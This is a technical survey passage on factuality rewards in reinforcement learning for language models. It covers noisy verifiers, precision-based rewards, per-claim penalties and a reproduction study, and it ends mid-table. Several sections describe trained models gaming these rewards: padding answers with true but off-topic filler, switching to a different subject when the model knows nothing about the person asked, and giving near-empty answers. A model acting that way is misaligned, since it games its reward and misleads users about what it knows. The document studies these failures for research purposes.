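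*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) examines persistent errors. Earlier researchers had reported that models learned mathematics almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys as from correct ones. Zhu and Kang rechecked the wrong answers used in one such experiment and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because those answers were in fact correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the software had failed to match a correct answer written in a different form.

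They then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the 12,769 problems whose keys really were wrong. Its accuracy was 8.5 to 10.0 points lower than after training on correct keys, and no better than when the reward only checked that the answer was in the required format. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, starting at 1.5 points when 10% were wrong. With half the keys wrong, Dr. GRPO and four other variants of GRPO all scored at least 3.1 points below ordinary GRPO trained on correct keys.

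Zhu and Kang found a similar loss with human mistakes. They checked 600 examples from a dataset for turning questions into database queries and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones.

The wrong mathematics keys came from the model's own earlier mistakes, so the model could easily reproduce them. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with correct keys. A claim verifier could create the same problem if web pages repeat a misconception that the model has also learned, because the verifier would then support the same false claim every time.

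### Random and learnable errors

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and concluded that most of these disagreements come from comparing different kinds of error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on something else about the prompt or response, in which case the model may learn to produce or avoid it. Random errors mostly slow learning, as Rad and colleagues found. False acceptances that the model can learn to produce may stop or reverse its progress. Zhu and Kang's wrong keys are also systematic, and Gupta and Joshi class them among the errors that gradually reduce accuracy.

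Even random errors can lower a model's final accuracy. El Mansouri and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with Dr. GRPO. The model reached 52.2% accuracy with correct rewards, but 39.5% when the grader accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model lost less than 2 percentage points under the same conditions.

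El Mansouri and colleagues trained with a penalty for moving away from the original model. A weaker reward signal cannot move the model as far against that penalty, so longer training may not close the gap. Rad and colleagues trained without the penalty, but they derive a similar limit when they add it to their theory. El Mansouri and colleagues also tried subtracting the false-acceptance rate from each reward and dividing by J, which raised the Qwen model's accuracy to 45.2%. The subtraction cancels in Dr. GRPO, so this correction just increases the reward's weight relative to the penalty.

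In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on decimal arithmetic, where they could compute every correct answer. Random flips at moderate rates delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

When the grader instead accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the correct one, learning stalled. By about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, so almost all the responses in a group scored 1 and their advantages were close to zero. A claim verifier that misses small mistakes in dates or figures could have the same effect.

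The outcome was sometimes much worse when the grader accepted any response with a particular surface feature. In this study, Gupta and Joshi report accuracy of 85.6% after clean training, 64.3% with one such feature and 0.6% with another. The first feature was compatible with correct arithmetic, but the second was tied to a way of answering that gave wrong results, so training rewarded the model for abandoning the correct method. The initial error rate did not predict the outcome, since one pattern of false acceptances caused collapse while another with a strictly higher error rate caused only a plateau. Measuring a claim verifier's a and b once, before training, therefore cannot rule out this kind of failure.

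Systematic false rejections were less harmful. When the grader rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and reached nearly the same accuracy as with clean rewards. It could switch because the same number is just as correct in another format. A model writing a biography has no such alternative when a verifier rejects obscure details, so the easiest way to avoid rejection is to leave them out.

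## Precision with a bonus for detail

Developers used precision to rank finished answers before they used it in reinforcement learning. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama 2 70B with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. For each instruction that called for facts, the model wrote several answers. A smaller model split each answer into claims, and another checked every claim against ten Wikipedia passages. The answers with the highest and lowest shares of correct claims became a pair.

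The checker agreed only weakly with human annotators. When it ranked answers by number of errors, its rank correlation with the annotators was 0.34, which means it ordered about two thirds of answer pairs as they did, ignoring ties. Training on pairs ranked by the checker still reduced errors. False claims per biography fell from 26.8 to 23.9, though correct ones also fell, from 21.1 to 19.8. On more general factual questions, false claims fell from 29.0 to 19.0 and correct ones rose slightly, from 16.7 to 17.5.

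This training also made the model less helpful. In 40.8% of comparisons, an automatic judge preferred its answers to those of a model trained only to follow instructions. When Lin and colleagues added pairs ranked for helpfulness, the figure rose to 51.7%. They also tried ranking answers by the sum of their precision and helpfulness scores, but this did not clearly improve either. Chen and colleagues later also used a single sum, with different terms.

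### The break-even probability of precision

Suppose a response has S supported claims out of T, and the model is considering one more. Let q be the chance that the verifier supports the new claim. Expected precision goes from S/T to (S + q)/(T + 1), a change of

(q − S/T)/(T + 1)

Adding a claim raises expected precision only if q, the claim's probability of passing, is greater than S/T, the response's current precision. Current precision is therefore the break-even probability. Similarly, removing a claim raises expected precision whenever that claim is less likely to pass than the response's average claim.

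Cutting a below-average claim raises the average, which can leave other claims below it. Suppose a model knows four facts about someone, with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60 of being judged supported. Stating all four gives an expected precision of 0.79. The last two are below this average, and dropping them raises it to 0.93. The 0.90 claim is now below average too, so the model maximizes plain precision by stating only the surest fact, for an expected precision of 0.95.

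Verifier errors do not move this threshold if they are equally likely for every claim. A new claim with probability p of being true passes with probability q = a + J × p, and the response's expected observed precision is a + J × its true precision. So q exceeds expected observed precision exactly when p exceeds true precision. Errors only shrink the gain or loss, multiplying it by J.

The threshold does move when some kinds of true claim are harder to confirm. Response B has 20 claims and an expected observed precision of 0.65. If the verifier rejects 35% of true but obscure details, as in the earlier example, a detail that the model is certain to get right has a 65% chance of passing. Adding it to B does not raise the expected score, and adding it to A, which has an expected observed precision of 0.80, lowers it.

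### One more claim in the denominator

In the reward that Chen and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, precision is the first of three terms:

reward = S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The second term is a bonus for detail, weighted by λ, and the third is a bonus for relevance, weighted by μ. A response that does not put its reasoning and its answer between the required markers gets a reward of −1 instead. The verifier scores only the answer, so mistakes in the reasoning lower the reward only if they carry over into the answer.

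Chen and colleagues added 1 to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a response contains no claims. This has the same effect as giving every response one extra unsupported claim, which matters a lot in a short response and very little in a long one. If P is the precision and T is the number of claims, the first term equals PT/(T + 1), which rises with T when P is held fixed. A response with one correct claim and no others scores 0.50, and one with fifty scores 0.98, whereas plain precision would give both a 1.

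| Response | True S/(T + 1) | Expected observed S/T | Expected observed S/(T + 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (5 claims, 5 true) | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| B (20 claims, 16 true) | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| C (40 claims, 26 true) | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.52 |

The order stays the same, but A's expected lead over B shrinks from 0.15 to 0.05. In a group of these three responses, B now scores slightly above the average instead of slightly below it, so training encourages B as well as A. Verifier noise also reverses the order of A and B more often, because the gap has shrunk much more than the noise. If the verifier's errors are independent, B outscores A in 32% of comparisons and ties in another 9%, up from 19% and 6% under plain precision.

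By the same algebra as before, the break-even probability of smoothed precision is the response's current score, S/(T + 1). For the model with four facts, the expected scores for stating one, two, three and four of them are 0.48, 0.62, 0.64 and 0.63, so the best answer now contains three facts instead of one.

### The log bonus and the judge

A reward of λ × S would pay the same amount for every supported claim. The logarithm pays less for each additional one. Going from 4 supported claims to 9 adds as much as going from 9 to 19. With the bonus included, the break-even probability becomes

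S/(T + 1) ÷ [1 + λ(T + 2) log((S + 2)/(S + 1))]

The table below converts this threshold into the minimum probability of being true that another claim needs to raise the expected reward. The calculations use natural logarithms, the example verifier and each response's expected number of supported claims.

| Response | Plain precision | Smoothed precision | With λ = 0.01 | With λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
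| A | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

Under plain precision, adding claims to A can't raise the expected score, because all of A's claims are already true. Smoothing makes it worthwhile to add a claim with an 82% chance of being true. A bonus weight of 0.01 changes little, but a weight of 0.1 makes it worthwhile to add claims to C even if they are barely more likely to be true than false.

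Verifier errors shrink differences in precision more than differences in the bonus. If the verifier misses a fifth of the supported claims in every response, log(1 + S) falls by nearly the same amount for all of them, and the shared drop cancels in the advantage. Differences in precision shrink by the factor J, so a noisier verifier gives the bonus more relative weight, as if λ had been divided by J. With λ = 0.1 and perfect verdicts, A, B and C score 1.01, 1.05 and 0.96. With the example verifier they score about 0.83, 0.88 and 0.84, so C overtakes A.

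The judge term compares the response with an answer from a copy of the original model, before any factuality training. The same copy then judges which of the two follows the instructions better and is of higher quality. The judging prompt says that it need not consider factual accuracy and should not let length influence its choice. Using one model for both jobs avoids running a second one, but limits the judge to the ability of an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

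Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1, which is worth about two supported claims in a 20-claim response. The judge's decision is binary, so one wrong decision changes the reward by 0.1, somewhat more than the typical verifier noise of 0.08 in a response like B.

### Training and main results

Llama 4 wrote the 7,000 training questions, imitating a mix of real chatbot queries and factual test questions. A typical question is why some materials conduct electricity better than others. Chen and colleagues used about 3,000 for supervised training and 4,000 for reinforcement learning.

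In the supervised stage, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote ten answers to each question. It followed two handwritten examples of step-by-step reasoning, which involved recalling facts, double-checking dates and names, and leaving out anything that seemed doubtful. The model then trained on the answer with the highest precision. This stage raised average precision across six test sets from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5. Some of that fall may come from picking the most precise of ten answers, which can favour short answers even when they are no more accurate.

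The reinforcement learning stage used Dr. GRPO and made one pass through the questions. The verifier and the training each used 32 graphics processors, and generating the answers used another 8.

The main model has λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward contains no log bonus. Its average precision was 68.1%, with 29.0 supported claims per answer. GPT-4o, a separate judge, preferred its answers to the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons. The gains varied between test sets. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8. On a set of especially hard questions, precision rose from 22.2% to 54.8% and supported claims from 7.8 to 20.2, although GPT-4o preferred the new answers only 47.1% of the time. On LongFact, whose questions call for several paragraphs, the number of supported claims hardly changed.

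For these tests Chen and colleagues ran the original VeriScore, which used different models from the training verifier. They offer this as partial evidence that the model had not simply learned the quirks of one verifier. It is only partial because both versions search the web in the same way and count a claim without evidence as unsupported, so a model that had learned to avoid hard-to-find facts would score well on both. Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation, citing its cost.

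Asked about Bellevue Hospital in New York, for example, the original model named a founder, gave a date for a fatal riot and said that the emergency department had over 170,000 visits a year. Chen and colleagues mark details of this kind as false. The trained model described the emergency department only as one of the busiest in the city. It added the hospital's correct street address, which the original answer lacked, but gave it twice. It also wrote that Bellevue, like many healthcare facilities, played a critical role in the response to COVID-19.

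### Five versions of the reward

Chen and colleagues then varied the weights. In the table below, the first row shows the model before any factuality training, and the counts are averages per answer across the six test sets.

| Reward | λ | μ | Precision | Supported | Unsupported | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Smoothed precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
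| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision and the second-highest number of supported claims, which makes it the best by the verifier's measures alone. But it also has the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues read its answers and found that general statements that were correct but had little to do with the question had inflated both measures.

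They consider either of the two models with a win rate above 50% a reasonable choice. The one with the small log bonus produces 13% more supported claims than the main model, but its precision is 1 point lower and its win rate is 2.6 points lower. They report a single result for each setting, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

Chance, or a lucky discovery during training, may also explain part of the bonus's large effect in the third row. At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward through the bonus, while the accompanying rise in precision adds about 0.05. The model therefore gained far more from making claims that were easy to support than from making more of them.

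### Why precision alone did not shorten the answers

Chen and colleagues warn that rewarding factuality alone makes answers much shorter and less detailed, and they report seeing this in their own experiments. But in their precision-only run, supported claims rose from 17.5 after supervised training to 30.0, above the original model's 23.5, while the win rate fell to 43.5%.

The smoothed denominator is one possible explanation, since it favours longer answers of equal precision. Amatya and colleagues point out that it does so even when λ is 0. The preference is strong enough to keep a model from giving only one or two safe claims, but it weakens quickly as answers grow. At 70% precision, going from 30 claims to 40 raises the reward by only 0.006. Chen and colleagues did not train a model on S/T for comparison, so their results don't isolate the effect of the added 1.

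The break-even rule suggests another explanation, which also applies to plain precision. A model can raise its average by adding strong claims as well as by dropping weak ones. After supervised training the model's precision was about 56%, so adding any claim with a better chance of passing than that would raise the expected reward. Safe general statements pass easily. Suppose the model adds 20 true general statements to response B, and the verifier accepts 95% of them. The expected count goes from 13 out of 20 to 32 out of 40, a precision of 0.80, so B matches A's expected score by doubling in length. Under the smoothed reward, padding earns more than cutting, since the padded response scores 0.78 and A scores 0.67.

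This fits the low win rate and what Chen and colleagues found when they read the answers. It also fits older results from Lin and colleagues. In their small experiment with biographies, ranking pairs by precision raised the number of correct claims per answer from 13.4 to 15.4. In their main experiment, answers got slightly shorter on average for biographies but longer on both of the other factual test sets. Whether precision shortens answers probably depends on whether it is easier for the model to add safe claims or leave out doubtful ones. There are plenty of safe claims to add about how credit card interest works, but few about an obscure person unless the model changes the subject.

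In one early experiment, the model scored well for both precision and detail by giving correct facts that did not answer the question. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it said that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few specific details about his work, then gave many correct facts about immigration law instead. VeriScore rewarded these facts because it does not test whether a claim answers the question. Chen and colleagues point out that a model could even recite the same Wikipedia article in reply to every prompt.

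The log bonus cannot prevent this, because filler claims raise S like any others. *Only Say What You Know*, which uses this reward as a baseline, presents the detail and relevance terms together as a guard against overly short responses. The ablation suggests that the two terms have different effects. Without the judge, the win rate fell further when the detail term was added, from 43.5% to 36.9%. Adding the judge to smoothed precision raised the win rate by 10.9 points but barely changed the number of supported claims.

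The judge term is small, however. A 10-point drop in a model's win rate lowers its average reward by only 0.01, while going from 29.0 to 44.2 supported claims at λ = 0.1 raises it by about 0.04. This may be why the win rate dropped below 50% again in the last row of the table.

Even with λ = 0.01, padding may still raise the full reward. The averages in the table give a reward of about 0.80 for the model trained without the judge and 0.74 for the model trained on all three terms, even though the second model's answers are more relevant. This calculation is rough because the verifier and judge used in training differ from those used in the tests. But to close the gap, the judge would have to prefer the second model's answers about 75 percentage points more often than the first's, and GPT-4o's preferences differed by only 15 points. The judge term seems to have steered training away from padding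 without removing the reward for it, so a longer run might still have produced padding.

### Matching the lengths of preference pairs

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with DPO for comparison. They sampled ten answers to each question and chose the pair with the largest difference in precision, requiring that the difference exceed 10 percentage points and that the better answer's length be within 10% of the worse one's. They dropped questions with no qualifying pair, which left about 3,700 pairs.

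The length condition is there because removing false statements makes an answer shorter as well as more precise. In pairs not matched for length, the preferred answer is therefore usually the shorter one. DPO uses only the two texts and which one is preferred, not their precision scores. Brevity is easier to learn than accuracy, and the model can fit most of the pairs by writing less. Lin and colleagues had no length condition, but they discarded pairs whose helpfulness scores differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale.

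Response A could never be paired with B or C under the 10% rule. The remaining pairs mostly contain answers of similar length, so the answer with higher precision usually also has more supported claims. This doesn't always hold, because an answer can stay the same length while replacing specific statements with vague ones that yield fewer claims to check.

With matched pairs, DPO did not shorten the answers. Supported claims rose from 17.5 after supervised training to 25.7, and precision rose to 67.8%, almost the same as the main model's. But the win rate was only 37.8%, because controlling for length did not stop the answers from becoming less relevant.

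Part of the difference between this win rate and the main model's 54.4% comes from the reward, since the preference pairs didn't account for relevance. The precision-only reinforcement learning run, which is a fairer comparison, reached 69.7% precision, 30.0 supported claims and a win rate of 43.5%, better than DPO on all three. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) adopted the same 10% limit when they built preference pairs for Qwen3 models.

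## What an independent reproduction found

Most of the evidence so far for Chen and colleagues' reward comes from their own experiments. Amatya and colleagues trained the same base model with that method and four others, and none of the five made it substantially more factual. Their training run for this reward was too short to refute the published results, but the answers they collected show how several scoring rules treat claims that are true but off-topic, and answers that make almost no claims.

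### Five methods on one base model

The five methods turn verdicts into training signals in different ways. FLAME, the method of Lin and colleagues, ranks pairs of answers by precision. FactAlign labels each sentence, and also labels the whole answer good or bad depending on whether its F1@100 is above the model's own average. F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, where recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, capped at 1. Amatya and colleagues use the name FactGRPO for the reward of Chen and colleagues.

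KnowRL and FAITH grade short answers to questions with a known answer. KnowRL's main reward term gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer and adjusts the reward accordingly.

Amatya and colleagues applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using that method's own data and published settings. They trained adapters, small sets of added weights, and left the original weights fixed. They tested every model on 495 biography requests and on the 253 more general instructions in Alpaca-Fact. VeriScore checked the claims in these responses against web search. GPT-4o graded the models' answers to 1,817 short questions from two other test sets.

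The table shows the long-form results for the prompts that every model answered. The "relevant" columns give precision after a language model filters out claims that do not address the prompt.

| Model | Claims per biography | Supported | Precision, biographies | Relevant | Precision, Alpaca-Fact | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.618 | 0.491 |
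| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.621 | 0.500 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.598 | 0.484 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.582 | 0.471 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.624 | 0.471 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.374 | 0.372 | 0.101 | 0.097 |

Only two long-form gains over the untrained model were statistically significant, both on biographies. FAITH's gain in filtered precision came from answers a few words long. FactGRPO's filtered F1@K rose from 0.325 to 0.342, but this gain is not significant if K is slightly higher. On TruthfulQA, one of the short-question sets, FactGRPO's accuracy fell from 41.6% to 23.1%. Nearly all of that fall happened in supervised training, before the reward was used.

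### A tenth of the published training

The FactGRPO run lasted 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the published experiment, and it trained an adapter, whereas Chen and colleagues updated the whole model. The average reward stayed between 0.69 and 0.74, with no clear trend. Biography precision was 0.353 after supervised training alone and 0.342 after reinforcement learning. The FactGRPO results therefore mostly reflect the supervised model. Amatya and colleagues say that the run shows the limits of a tenth of the training, not of the method. Before they evaluated the model, they had predicted a gain far below the published one.

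Amatya and colleagues left out the judge term in their first run. Precision rose above the untrained model's by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with published gains of 21.2 and 19.5. The number of supported claims fell slightly on both sets, whereas it had risen in the published experiment. A second run with the judge term gave nearly the same results, so they used that run for the main comparison. In both runs, they set the weight of the log bonus to zero, as Chen and colleagues did for their main model.

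Each method had only one training run in the common comparison. The significance tests resample the prompts, so they account for some prompts being easier than others but not for how a method's results could change if it were trained again.

Scores from the two papers are also hard to compare directly. For the same untrained model, Chen and colleagues measured 25.9% precision on biographies and 30.7 supported claims per Alpaca-Fact answer, while Amatya and colleagues measured 35.8% and 20.0. Both groups used VeriScore, so the differences must come from how they ran it or how they generated the answers.

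Two other groups used this kind of reward as a baseline, with mixed results. In *Only Say What You Know*, the reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's average recall from 67.7% to 80.6% and left its average precision almost unchanged (62.9% to 63.0%). On the especially hard questions of the Factory test set, recall rose from 59.8% to 84.4% but precision fell from 58.9% to 50.1%, because the model stated more facts but also more false or unconfirmed claims. With Qwen3-8B, neither average changed much.

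The other group, Chen and colleagues in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, cut the share of incorrect claims in the biographies Qwen3-8B wrote from 76.2% to 51.7%, but the model's score on a general test of helpfulness fell from 54.7 to 42.2. Longer training with claim verdicts can therefore change a model more than it did in the reproduction, where the results were flat.

### True claims that do not answer the question

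Amatya and colleagues call supported but irrelevant claims "filler claims", such as the facts about immigration law in the answer about Leon Wildes. They found filler claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. The average FactGRPO reward rose with the number of filler claims in a biography.

The formula rewards filler claims that are likely to pass verification. Suppose a biography has 25 claims and the verifier supports 10 of them, close to FactGRPO's averages. Its smoothed precision, S/(T + 1), is 10/26, or 0.38. If the model adds five filler claims that each have a 95% chance of passing, the expected score rises to 14.75/31, or 0.48. That gain is almost as large as the 0.1 the judge can award for the whole answer. In the second run, the judge preferred FactGRPO's answers to the untrained model's about a third of the time, so the judge's score contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward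 of about 0.3.

The effect is strongest when the model has no information about the subject. When asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, FactGRPO replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. This response had a smoothed precision of 0.93. The disclaimer alone would have contained no claims and scored zero.

When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China and scored 0.84. When asked about Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and scored 0.67. All three answers would have received a higher reward than a typical biography that stayed on its subject. They come from the run without the judge, but the judge's bonus of at most 0.1 would not have changed this ranking.

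FactGRPO's 36% was the lowest rate of any model that answered at length, and the highest was 46%, so the figure is not evidence that this reward taught the model to write filler. The relevance filter removed about 1.1 supported claims from FactGRPO's average biography and 1.4 from the untrained model's. The untrained model already wrote filler, and the short training run seems neither to have strengthened nor removed the habit.

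The Alpaca-Fact results give slightly more reason for concern. For the models that answered at length, filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact. FactGRPO fell the most on Alpaca-Fact, from the highest precision of any model to a tie for the lowest among those that answered at length. However, its filtered precision did not differ significantly from the untrained model's.

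These falls are upper bounds, because the filter removes too many claims. Where the two human annotators agreed, they judged 99% of the claims the language model kept to be relevant, but only 55% of the claims it removed to be irrelevant. The real falls could be little more than half as large.

Amatya and colleagues suggest investigating rewards that credit only relevant and supported claims. If irrelevant claims still counted in T, adding one would lower precision, so the model would be rewarded for leaving out filler. But with a filter this strict, the model would also lose reward for many claims that do answer the question. If irrelevant claims counted in neither S nor T, filler would not affect precision, and the model would usually lose less reward when the filter made a mistake.

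### Answers with almost no claims

FAITH's biographies averaged 3 words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. VeriScore found an average of 0.6 claims per answer, 0.4 of them supported. FAITH had the highest biography precision of all the models but the lowest F1@K, at 0.037, because 0.4 supported claims is 2% of the target of 20.

FAITH's supervised training data consists of brief answers to factual questions, and the model was already writing three-word biographies before reinforcement learning began, so precision did not cause these short answers. But a developer who tracked only precision would have concluded that the trained model wrote better biographies than the untrained one.

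Precision is undefined for an answer with no claims, so a developer has to choose a score for it. Amatya and colleagues gave such answers zero, which put FAITH's average precision on Alpaca-Fact at 0.101. When they excluded these answers, the average rose to 0.781. The ratio of the two figures implies that only about 13% of FAITH's answers, or 32 of 248, contained any claims.

*FActScore* (2023) averages its score over only the prompts that a model responds to, and warns that a model can score higher by abstaining often or stating fewer facts. A released KnowRL model benefited in a similar way on 500 short questions, where the published accuracy measure excludes refusals. Amatya and colleagues found that its accuracy rose from 2.0% to 5.7% after training, but the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

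If an empty answer counts as perfectly precise, a model trained with reinforcement learning can get the maximum score by making no claims. If the developer drops empty answers from the group, they get no advantage value, so training neither encourages nor discourages them directly. If empty answers score zero, training discourages them whenever another answer in the group has a supported claim.

Smoothed precision gives an empty answer a score of 0 without a special rule, because 0/(0 + 1) is 0. This discourages empty answers, but it also gives "I don't know" the same score as a biography in which every claim is false. When the model has no information about a person, guessing or changing the subject can therefore earn a higher reward than saying "I don't know."

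### Scoring every model with every reward

If the five rewards all measured factuality, they should rank answers similarly. Amatya and colleagues tested this by scoring each model's answers with every method's reward. They left out FAITH's answers because those were too short for a fair comparison. The table gives the difference from the untrained model's score. Each reward has its own scale, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

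| Reward | FLAME's answers | FactAlign's answers | KnowRL's answers | FactGRPO's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | −0.09 | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.40 |
| FactAlign | −0.25 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −2.24 |
| KnowRL | +0.05 | +0.03 | 0.00 | −0.35 |
| FactGRPO | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +1.03 |
| FAITH | +2.16 | +0.03 | −0.32 | −3.97 |

The rewards rank the models' answers very differently. FLAME's reward scores the untrained model's answers above FLAME's own, while the KnowRL and FAITH rewards do the reverse. Only the FactAlign and FactGRPO rewards significantly favor the answers of the model trained on them. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards favor length, format or brevity more than the factuality that the benchmarks measure.

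The other models had not learned to write the markers that FactGRPO's reward requires, so all their answers scored −1. This accounts for some of the disagreement, and it has little to do with how the rewards combine verdicts.

Without the format check, FactGRPO's lead would probably disappear. On biographies, a rough calculation from the average precision and claim counts gives a smoothed precision of about 0.34 for the untrained model and 0.33 for FactGRPO. On Alpaca-Fact, both models score about 0.60.

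Length also affects the first row. Amatya and colleagues divided the FLAME, FactAlign and FAITH rewards by the number of words in the answer. Dividing makes sense for a total that grows with length, but FLAME's reward for factual prompts is precision, which doesn't grow with length. If two answers both had a precision of 0.36, a 300-word answer would score 1.2 per thousand words and a 600-word answer would score 0.6. After the division, FLAME's reward may therefore rank some answers lower only because they are longer.

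### Checking the same claims against Wikipedia

The choice of evidence affected the scores more than any training method did, except for FAITH, which collapsed into very short answers. When Amatya and colleagues rechecked the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about twenty points for every model that answered at length, including the untrained model, which fell from 0.351 to 0.140. Under web search, the other models that answered at length were all within 7 points of the untrained model.

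The part of this fall that all responses share cancels in the advantage, but the differences between responses also shrink. The Wikipedia check supported almost none of the claims that web search had rejected, and only about two fifths of the claims that web search had accepted. If that fraction is the same for true and false claims, both acceptance rates fall to two fifths of their former values, and so does J. The example verifier's J would drop from 0.75 to 0.30, making the training signal from precision much weaker. J would fall less if the Wikipedia check mostly removed false claims that web search had wrongly supported.

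The ranking of the models also changed. FactGRPO and FLAME had slightly lower biography precision than the untrained model under web search but higher precision under Wikipedia, and the Wikipedia difference was significant for FactGRPO. The relevance filter also put both above the untrained model. One possible reason is that an article about a person rarely supports general statements about their profession, so checking against it also removes some filler.

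The effect of changing the evidence depends on how much the new source covers. *VeriFact* (2025) compared live Google searches with a fixed collection of web pages on 10,751 claims from one set of responses and 11,831 from another. The share of supported claims followed a similar pattern with both sources, although more claims remained undecided with the fixed pages. A developer who wants to avoid searching the web during training would probably get results closer to live search from a collection of several pages than from a single encyclopedia article.

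## Counting supported claims and charging for each one

If the reward is observed S, the number of claims the verifier accepts, a further claim with probability p of being true adds a + J × p to the expected reward. For the example verifier, a certainly true claim adds 0.80 and a certainly false one adds 0.05. Because no claim lowers the reward, the model can keep raising its expected reward by padding the response until it reaches its maximum length. The log bonus in Chen and colleagues' reward shrinks the gain from each further claim, but never to zero.

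The same problem arose with a model for recognizing emotions. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a scoring method that ignored synonyms, so extra emotion words didn't lower the score, and each one might match the reference list. The model produced long lists of emotion words. The researchers fixed this by multiplying the reward by a penalty based on the lengths of the model's list and the reference list. A biography prompt usually has no reference list, but a developer can still subtract a fixed amount from the reward for each claim.

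### A price per claim

With a price of ε, the reward is

sum over claims of (verdict − ε) = S − ε × T

A supported claim earns 1 − ε and an unsupported one loses ε. If the verifier has probability q of supporting a new claim, adding that claim changes the expected reward by q − ε. The break-even probability is therefore ε for every claim, whereas under precision it depends on the rest of the response. The model that knew four facts maximized precision by stating only the surest one. When ε is 0.5, it maximizes expected reward by stating all four, since even the least certain has a 60% chance of being supported.

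*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) applies the same rule to questions with one short answer. With a deduction of 0.85 per answer, a correct answer scores 0.15, a wrong one scores −0.85 and "I don't know" scores 0, so answering has a positive expected reward only if the model has more than an 85% chance of being right.

### Pricing claims in *Think Through Uncertainty*

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a penalty for each claim, using the prompts from Chen and colleagues. Their model first generates reasoning about the question that includes its confidence in each fact. It then lists its claims, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. A further prompt then turns the claims with a confidence of at least 0.8 into prose.

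One of Liu and Wang's worked examples concerns the Haymarket riot of 1886. The claim that police killed two demonstrators the day before has a confidence of 0.4, and the vaguer claim that police killed several has 0.95. They set ε to 0.6. If those confidences match the claims' chances of being supported, the specific claim lowers the reward by 0.20 on average and the vaguer one raises it by 0.35, so training favours the vaguer one.

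A response receives its total as the reward only if it follows the required format and scores above 0.7 on each of relevance, verifiability and faithfulness. Otherwise, it gets −1. Claims are relevant if they address the question, and verifiable if a reader could check each one on its own. The list of claims is faithful if it adds nothing to the reasoning. A smaller judge, also Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, scores these three properties.

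The relevance condition matters because the per-claim deduction does not prevent true filler. A general statement with a 95% chance of passing still adds 0.35 to the reward on average, so twenty of them add 7. The model also writes its own list of claims, so it can split one true statement into four overlapping claims and quadruple the reward for it. None of the three conditions directly forbids this.

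Liu and Wang first used supervised training to teach the model the format, then reinforcement learning to reward relevance, verifiability and faithfulness. The next stage was meant to calibrate the model, so that its stated confidence matched how often its claims were correct. Out of four responses, they took the one whose stated confidences were furthest off, had a larger model correct the confidences without changing the claims, and used DPO to make the corrected version more likely. Finally, they trained the model with GRPO on the reward that includes a penalty for each claim, using four responses per prompt.

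In this last stage, the advantage applies only to the tokens that state claims. The training code uses a special marker in the text to find where the confidence reasoning begins, and it excludes that reasoning and the confidence figures. Without this mask, rewarding a response with many supported claims would also reinforce whatever confidences it contained.

The table shows the percentage of claims that VeriScore supported after each stage.

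| Stage | FactBench | LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
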